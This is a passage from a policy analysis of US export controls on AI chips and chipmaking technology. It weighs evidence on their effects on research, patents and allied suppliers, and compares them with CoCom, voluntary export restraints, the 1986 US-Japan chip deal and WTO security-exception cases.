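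The exemption covers results but not equipment, so the university would still need a license to send those colleagues a restricted chip. It also does not cover a company's confidential manufacturing details, so sharing those with the student could still be a deemed export. A laboratory that lets a sponsor forbid publication loses the exemption for that work.

Export controls are therefore most likely to affect research in company laboratories and projects that share equipment. They may also discourage lawful work if scientists are unsure what the exemption covers. Many Chinese scientists work at restricted institutions. Crosignani and colleagues counted 732 Chinese organizations on three BIS lists, of which 235 were universities or other institutions.

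Visa and funding rules affect many of the same scientists. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred graduate students and researchers with certain ties to institutions that Washington links to the Chinese military. Since the start of fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research involving any organization on its "1286" list, according to the compliance data company Kharon. Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* reports that a US national security list now includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading universities.

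The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, plans to go further in fiscal 2027 by barring organizations on the Entity List from projects it supports, according to Tang (2026), in *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper. An American professor could still lawfully publish with a colleague at a listed university, but not as part of a project the foundation pays for. The plan would use an export control list to restrict research that export law exempts. Tang predicts that American academics will cut back on cooperation with China in general, though the newspaper has an interest in opposing the plan.

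### Joint papers, patents and researchers' movement

Chinese scientists publish more papers with foreign co-authors than they did in 2018, but these papers are a smaller share of their output. In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) found that China's total output rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. Subtracting the purely domestic papers leaves about 140,000 international ones in 2018 and 230,000 in 2025. Their share fell from 23 to about 18 percent because domestic research grew faster.

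Wagner found that the international share fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in sensitive fields such as computer science, materials science and engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If security rules had caused the fall, the sensitive fields should have had the biggest declines.

This is evidence against a general retreat from sensitive research, but it does not show that the rules had no effect. Wagner counted partners from every foreign country, so Chinese computer scientists could have replaced American colleagues with Europeans. Their international work might have grown faster without the rules. Wagner makes no claim about causes. A preliminary analysis found that Chinese computer science papers used fewer security-related terms after 2018, while such terms became more common worldwide. Some authors may therefore be describing similar work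 in safer language.

Patent evidence is similarly mixed. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used patent filings to track knowledge flows between China and the United States from 2015 to 2020 in about 39,000 narrow fields. It found no significant effect overall but clear declines in a limited number of fields. Declines were more likely where inventions relied heavily on basic science and China was close to catching up with the United States. Tariffs, investment screening, visa rules and export controls all changed in those years, and the researchers say their method cannot separate the effects of each.

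The World Bank study comes closer to isolating the effect of an export list. Cao and colleagues found that Chinese companies had fewer American co-inventors per patent after BIS added them to the Entity List. They also found that American firms with Chinese collaborators patented less after BIS listed companies in their field. The study excluded universities and research institutes, so it does not show whether a listing has the same effect on academic work.

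Cao and colleagues also describe research on the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage. After it began, Chinese scientists who had worked with American colleagues published less. The campaign relied on criminal investigations rather than export licenses, but it began in 2018, the year American listings of Chinese firms started to rise sharply.

The same overlap makes it hard to explain changes in where researchers go. The visa proclamation and the Entity List both apply to some of China's leading technical universities, so either could have caused a fall in the number of their graduates in American laboratories. None of these studies estimates how many hires or visits the deemed export rule has prevented, and the separate effect of export controls on academic research is largely unmeasured.

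### Does divergence add leakage or cost?

Even a perfectly coordinated control would cost exporters sales and give Chinese firms a reason to innovate. Divergence adds leakage only if a buyer can get from one country what another refuses to sell. Crosignani and colleagues come closest to testing this. They studied companies in the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and Canada that supplied Chinese firms before the United States put those firms on its export control lists. These suppliers' revenue rose by roughly 14 to 17 percent relative to similar companies whose Chinese customers were not listed.

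American suppliers lost revenue after the same kind of event, as would be expected if some of the business moved to allies. Across suppliers from all foreign countries, the increase was only about 3 to 5 percent and at most weakly significant. The researchers suggest that allied companies gained more because their products were closer substitutes for American ones.

However, the data cover the suppliers' total revenue, not their sales to listed firms. Companies that supply China's leading technology firms may also have been growing faster for other reasons, such as rising worldwide demand for chips. The study did not compare allies that had matched the American controls with those that had not, so it cannot show that matching them would have stopped the gains.

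The 2007 rule is a counterexample. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent and their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, each relative to its earlier average. Other countries did not make up the loss, even though the United States had acted alone. How much a difference between regimes weakens export controls may therefore depend on whether another country makes a close substitute, as the Netherlands and Japan do for many chipmaking machines.

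The added cost is even less certain. Companies that sell from several countries must classify the same product under several sets of rules, but none of these studies separates that cost from the cost of complying with one strict regime. The New York Fed's finding that suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers suggests that uncertainty is expensive, but they did so under American rules alone. Carmakers' losses in the Nexperia dispute came from an export ban that would have stopped their chips even if every other government had shared one list.

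Park argues that American controls impose uneven costs on allied economies and that Washington should offset them to keep its partners. That is plausible for countries whose companies sell heavily to China, but Park does not estimate how large the costs are. A better test would track Chinese purchases of each type of chipmaking machine through 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands adopted some of the American controls but not others. If divergence causes leakage, China should have bought fewer of the machines the allies began to control and more of the close substitutes they did not. Researchers would need to know which sales each government licensed, but governments keep most of those decisions confidential.

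## Comparisons with CoCom and with the erosion of postwar trade rules

There is little data on how the current controls work, so people who argue about them often turn to history. To judge whether the controls can succeed, they usually look at CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to Communist countries. To judge the effects on world trade, they look at the decades when governments kept their promises on tariffs but limited imports in other ways.

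### How CoCom worked

CoCom began in 1949 and never had a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement," kept informal because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of restricted goods, which over the years included computers, software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machines and power-generating equipment. CoCom eventually had 17 members, including the United States, Japan and most of NATO.

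CoCom members had to agree unanimously to list an item, and they generally had to agree again before any of them could sell it to a Communist country. A French company could therefore lose a sale because Washington objected. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, notes that the United States used this veto power more than any other member. At Wassenaar, a veto like the one Russia now uses can keep an item off the list but cannot stop another member's sale.

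CoCom's early lists mostly reflected American interests, because Europe and Japan were recovering from the war and relied on American aid. By the 1980s they had advanced manufacturers of their own and wanted a shorter list, while Washington wanted a longer one. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) reports that the allies suspected American officials of wording the entries to restrict European and Japanese products but not competing American ones.

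A CoCom member could ask for an exception if it showed that an item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach a military user. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings. The machines probably helped the Soviets improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles.

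For part of the 1950s, China faced stricter controls than the Soviet Union. After China entered the Korean War, the allies set up a parallel committee, ChinCom, whose extra restrictions were known as the China differential. Britain dropped them in 1957, other members followed, and ChinCom merged into CoCom. The United States kept its own near-total embargo until Nixon's opening to Beijing. By the 1980s American policy had reversed because Washington wanted China's help against Moscow, even though China still had a Communist government. The Reagan administration let China buy technology at twice the level the Soviet Union had been allowed before Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan.

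### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The best-known violation of CoCom's controls began in 1981, when a Soviet import agency approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, for computer-controlled machines that could shape submarine propellers. The company had refused such requests before, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, helped adapt the machines. The new propellers made Soviet submarines much harder to track, and by one estimate new American tracking equipment would cost $8 billion.

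When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A Japanese court fined the company $15,000. Investigators found that Kongsberg had worked with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom since the early 1970s to sell potentially dangerous equipment to the Soviets.

In 1988 Congress restricted imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years but exempted some products the American military needed. It also let the government punish foreign companies for future CoCom violations and sue them for the cost of repairing American defenses. But Bown points out that heavier penalties give an ally a reason to keep new products off the control list. The MATCH Act would remove that option by extending American controls to the machines of countries that decline to adopt their own.

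### Why coordination may be harder now

Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom had many quarrels and leaks, even though conditions for cooperation were better than they are for today's allies. Its members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and they saw the danger again in crises over Berlin and Cuba. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of their total trade. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once.

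The countries that supply chip technology today disagree about how dangerous China is. The Netherlands and Germany are far from China, while South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Because Washington negotiates with each government separately, Chinese companies had time to stockpile machines between the American announcement of 2022 and the point when other countries acted.

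The worst alliance dispute of the CoCom years was over a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted exports of American equipment for the project, and in 1982 he extended the restrictions to European companies using American technology. Margaret Thatcher, one of his closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to fulfill their contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. The Dutch have a similar complaint about the MATCH Act, but ASML would find it harder to defy Washington because its machines need American-made parts.

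Lind and Mastanduno also expect the controls to keep growing, as Cold War controls did. In 1976 an influential Pentagon study, the Bucy Report, recommended controlling the know-how to design and make products as well as the products. It also argued for controlling ordinary commercial computers, because using them would make Soviet society readier for advanced technology. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on restricting personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Politicians added pressure by publicizing cases in which Western goods had helped the Soviet army, and presidents used the controls to punish Moscow for unrelated actions, such as putting dissidents on trial.

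American AI controls have also expanded, from chips and machines in 2022 to rented computing power in 2026. But expansion is not inevitable. Lind and Mastanduno acknowledge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list. BIS has also removed its control on model weights.

Soviet agents obtained a great deal of foreign technology despite the controls. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB officers were collecting it. The Pentagon, using documents from a Soviet source, estimated that this effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Pentagon may have overstated the effect, since it wanted tighter controls.

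In Lind and Mastanduno's view, the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the foreign technology it acquired. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, so they had little reason to stop work and install something new. Managers of one chemical plant made its British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three counterclockwise turns. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it.

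This is a strong reason not to expect China to stagnate as the Soviet Union did, but it also makes CoCom weaker evidence that controls on China will fail. If Soviet weaknesses explain most of the technology gap, we can learn little from the Cold War about how controls affect a capable economy.

The CoCom comparison also fits some products better than others. Soviet buyers could look for machine tools in half a dozen countries, but Chinese chipmakers that want extreme ultraviolet lithography machines have only one possible supplier, ASML. AI chips fit the comparison better because they are small, numerous and easy to resell.

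### Did CoCom help win the Cold War?

Marks gives CoCom much more credit, ranking export controls beside NATO among the main reasons the West prevailed. As evidence, he says visitors to Russia after 1989 found a society resembling America in the early 1950s. But central planning could have caused the same backwardness without an embargo.

In a study that Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, the economist Philip Hanson concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it delayed technical progress. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own program, but a delay of a few years is easier to believe than a decisive role in the Soviet collapse. Such a delay might still be valuable to governments that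 expect AI to advance quickly.

Marks doubts that CoCom's success can be repeated, because the Soviet Union and China had largely isolated their economies at the time. American trade with China grew from $5.2 billion in 1982 to $690.6 billion in 2022, a more than 40-fold increase after inflation. He concludes that the United States cannot control technology alone and should organize a new CoCom with effective enforcement.

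Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein have proposed something similar under the name "CoCom's daughter." Lind and Mastanduno oppose it because they think a formal organization would force governments to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing. They think South Korea, for example, might decline to join, and the United States would then have to threaten a country it had hoped to recruit. The Pax Silica coalition avoids this problem by asking very little of its members.

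### Encryption and satellites

Woodward and Rogoyski look for precedents in technologies that resemble AI more closely than machine tools do. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, which anyone could copy at almost no cost. American companies lobbied against the restrictions, and the government had lifted most of them by 2000.

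Open-weight AI models are as easy to copy as encryption software, but closed models are harder to reproduce. In the 1990s a competent programmer could turn a published encryption method into working software on an ordinary computer. Someone who reads a paper about a leading AI model needs thousands of chips, and usually some unpublished know-how, to train an equivalent. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this know-how can still spread, because experts move to the countries that offer the greatest rewards and the most powerful computing infrastructure. They think such moves could make controls largely ineffective over time.

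Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation to show how other countries respond to dependence. American control of GPS led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances would be even less credible for AI, because the models belong to private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

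Foreign companies can also respond by avoiding American components. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the decline to export restrictions that encouraged manufacturers to design satellites without American parts, though other changes in the industry may have contributed. For AI, the threat to American sales depends on how soon other countries can offer a good alternative, and Nvidia's best chip is much harder to replace than a satellite component.

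### Lower tariffs and "voluntary" limits

CoCom's main target, the Soviet Union, did not join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose members agreed to lower barriers to one another's goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Protectionist Turn* says the Soviet Union declined because it would not accept limits on export subsidies and other trade distortions. In 2001, China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has administered the GATT since 1995. American chip controls therefore restrict trade with a country to which the United States has made binding trade promises.

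GATT members set a maximum tariff for each product they negotiated over and lowered these ceilings in eight rounds of talks. The treaty also banned most quotas and required members to treat one another equally. A government could still restrict imports to protect an industry from a sudden surge, but it had to consult and compensate the exporting countries, and most scholars thought it had to restrict imports from all of them alike (Jones, *Voluntary Export Restraint*, 1989).

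Governments found it easier to ask one exporting country to limit its sales, usually while threatening something worse. By the 1980s, such "voluntary" restraints applied to goods including steel, televisions, shoes, cars and machine tools.

Exporters often accepted limits on their exports because scarcity raised their prices. Suppose Japanese companies sell a million televisions a year in the United States for $300 each. If a limit of 800,000 pushes the price to $340, they earn an extra $40 on each set they still sell, or $32 million. American buyers would also pay more under a tariff that raised the price by the same amount, but the $32 million would go to the US Treasury.

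Jones found that these deals tended to spread. A restraint on one country let its competitors sell more, so the importing government would ask them for restraints too, until something like a cartel controlled much of the world's trade in a product.

Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines, adopted under American pressure, resemble voluntary export restraints in some ways. In both cases, the exporting government adopts the limit under its own law and presents it as its own decision, but a more powerful government has asked for it and may act if it refuses. Voluntary restraints had a different purpose, which was to protect producers in the importing country that requested them. The Dutch controls keep machines from an importing country that wants them, at the request of a third country. Exporters under voluntary restraints could also charge a scarcity premium on the goods they still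 sold, but ASML cannot earn one on machines it is barred from selling.

### The chip arrangement of 1986

The United States and Japan reached one of the most disputed of these bargains over semiconductors. By the early 1980s Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. American producers accused them of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, and said Japan kept foreign chips out of its market.

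*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) describes the 1986 agreement with the United States in which Japan promised to stop dumping chips in American and other markets, and to help foreign companies win 20 percent of Japanese chip sales within five years. In March 1987 President Reagan declared that Japan had broken the agreement and announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports. This was the first American retaliation of this kind against Japan since the Second World War.

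The European Economic Community complained to the GATT about the promise on other markets, because its companies had to pay the higher prices too. Japan's trade ministry monitored each company's costs and export prices, asked companies not to sell below cost, and issued forecasts of demand to discourage overproduction, but it had not legally forbidden low-priced exports. Japan argued that requests like these, known as administrative guidance, were not restrictions because companies could ignore them.

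A GATT panel rejected this argument in 1988. Article XI of the treaty forbids export restrictions made effective through quotas, licenses "or other measures," and the panel decided that a measure need not be legally binding to count. It found that companies had enough incentive to comply and that the system depended on government action. It also ruled that delays of up to three months in issuing export licenses were a restriction.

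Governments therefore cannot avoid Article XI by making their requests in private. Because the article covers imports as well as exports, the ruling could also apply to China's unpublished guidance telling companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

The agreement also hurt American companies that bought chips. Memory prices rose sharply in 1988 when demand for computers recovered, and computer makers organized against the agreement. When the two governments renegotiated it in 1991, they dropped the terms on dumping and kept the 20 percent target. Foreign producers' share reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992.

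### The 1994 ban and the return of managed trade

Article 11 of the Agreement on Safeguards, one of the 1994 agreements that created the WTO, forbids members to seek or maintain voluntary export restraints. It also covers similar measures that protect an industry, such as export price monitoring and discretionary licensing. The ban probably does not apply to chip controls, because they are not meant to protect Chinese producers from imports.

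Some American policymakers now want to return to managed trade, in which governments negotiate the results of trade as well as its rules. In *After the WTO*, Tobin and Goldman support a "Board of Trade" as a realistic way to deal with China's distorted economy. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer proposed the board to Chinese officials in 2026. The US and Chinese governments would use it to set the terms of their trade sector by sector.

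Washington and Beijing have already bargained over export controls in this way, for example by trading access to chips for access to rare earths. As in 1986, other countries have had to accept the results. The two governments announced a deal, without the Dutch, to resume Nexperia's chip shipments, much as the United States and Japan had set terms for chip prices in Europe.

The 1986 arrangement is a weaker guide to whether such bargains will last. Japan depended on the United States for its defense and had strong reasons to avoid a trade war. China can withhold minerals that American manufacturers need, so punishing it for a broken promise would be much riskier than Reagan's tariffs on Japan were.

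### What the security exception allows

A government that restricts exports for security reasons may be breaking two GATT rules. Article XI forbids most export restrictions, including those imposed through licenses, and Article I requires equal treatment of other members. A license required for China but not for Japan looks like a breach of both. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) found that no GATT or WTO body had decided whether security controls break these rules, because governments usually go straight to the security exception in Article XXI.

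Article XXI(b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests." The action must also fit one of these descriptions:

- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or to other goods traded "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment."
- The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations."

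Few governments would have signed a treaty that let trade officials overrule their defense policy. But if the security exception had no limits, a member could escape any promise by citing security. The words "which it considers" leave much of the judgment to the member, but others can check whether the listed circumstances exist. The United States has long argued that the member alone decides whether the exception applies, and it did so even when Russia invoked the exception.

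| Year | Complaint | Who relied on security | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Czechoslovakia, against American export licensing | United States | GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 |
| 2019 | Ukraine, against limits on its goods crossing Russia | Russia | Russia won, but the panel said it could review the claim |
| 2020 | Qatar, over broadcast piracy | Saudi Arabia | The panel accepted part of the defense |
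| 2022 | China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, against steel and aluminum tariffs | United States | The United States lost |
| 2022 | Hong Kong, against a rule that its goods be labeled "China" | United States | The United States lost |

The 1949 case is the closest to today's dispute. Czechoslovakia, a GATT member in the Soviet bloc, complained that the United States was refusing licenses for exports to Eastern Europe. American officials said they were restricting goods that could add to military potential. Czechoslovakia replied that practically anything could. The other members voted without examining whether the licensing broke the rule on equal treatment.

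The 2019 panel gave the first detailed interpretation of the exception. It let governments define their own security interests in good faith but required panels to check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to those interests. The conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency. In 2020 Saudi Arabia failed the plausibility test on one point, because the panel could not see how refusing to prosecute a pirate broadcaster protected the country from terrorism. The United States lost in 2022 because the panels found no emergency grave enough to justify its measures.

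### China's complaint and the missing appeal body

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on December 12, 2022, three days after the steel rulings. It argued that the United States was using security as a pretext to preserve its technological lead, and that its extraterritorial rules forced other countries to follow. The United States answered that national security is a political matter the WTO cannot judge. China has expanded the complaint since then, most recently in January 2025, but has not taken it to a panel.

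Jaffe considers the case a close call. The United States would have trouble proving an emergency, since the 2022 panels required a near breakdown in relations. It would do better to argue that the controls concern supplies for the Chinese military. Jaffe draws on a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive they are, and whether the countries have military tensions. Reports that the Chinese military has acquired Nvidia chips despite the controls would support this argument.

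Other parts of American policy would be harder to defend. A panel might ask why a chip that threatens essential security may go to China once the government has collected 25 percent of its value. It might also question how much discretion BIS has over licenses. In a 2012 case about China's exports of raw materials, a panel said licensing can be lawful if it implements a restriction that an exception permits, but not if officials have undefined power to refuse licenses. The United States would have to show that its case-by-case review follows sufficiently clear standards.

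Controls on AI models raise a further difficulty, because the GATT covers only goods. A customer who uses a model over the internet, as Anthropic's foreign users did before the June 2026 letter, is probably buying a service. Services fall under a separate treaty, which has a similar security exception. WTO members have not settled whether a file of model weights sent electronically is a good or a service.

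Even a clear WTO ruling in China's favor might change nothing. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. WTO governments cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the losing side can leave a case unresolved by appealing. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023. It could do the same with a ruling on chips, and China would then not get the WTO's permission to retaliate. China has retaliated anyway by restricting exports of critical minerals.

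China is more exposed to complaints from other countries. It belongs to a substitute appeal arrangement with the EU and Japan, so a European or Japanese case against its rare earth controls could reach a final ruling. In 2014, China lost a case over its rare earth export limits, although it did not invoke the security exception then.

### Do AI controls erode the trade order?

Security controls on exports are as old as the GATT. Its members upheld American export licensing in 1949, the year CoCom began, and the GATT and CoCom coexisted for 45 years. A license requirement that keeps advanced chips from a Chinese weapons laboratory uses the GATT's security exception much as its drafters intended.

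The security justification is weaker when a government charges for permission to export, or suspends a control to win a concession in trade talks. Either makes it harder to believe that the government thought the restriction necessary for its security. Officials can answer that a reliable supply of rare earths is also a security interest, but that reasoning could extend to most of modern industry, as Czechoslovakia warned in 1949. Accepting it would also exempt more trade from the rules than CoCom did, because China trades far more with the West than the Soviet bloc ever did.

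Voluntary export restraints show how governments can weaken trade rules without repealing them. GATT members kept their tariff promises but moved protection into deals the treaty did not control, and they did not agree to ban such deals until 1994. Article XXI could weaken the rules in a similar way if governments use it for industrial policy or bargaining and no appeal body can set its limits. Some AI controls already go beyond the article's traditional use, although the core restrictions on military technology do not.

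Governments could make the exception harder to abuse without waiting for a new appeal body. Since 2012, WTO members have had to report all their quantitative restrictions on trade, including those imposed through discretionary licensing, and name the treaty provision that justifies each one. Jaffe found no sign that the United States had reported its chip controls.
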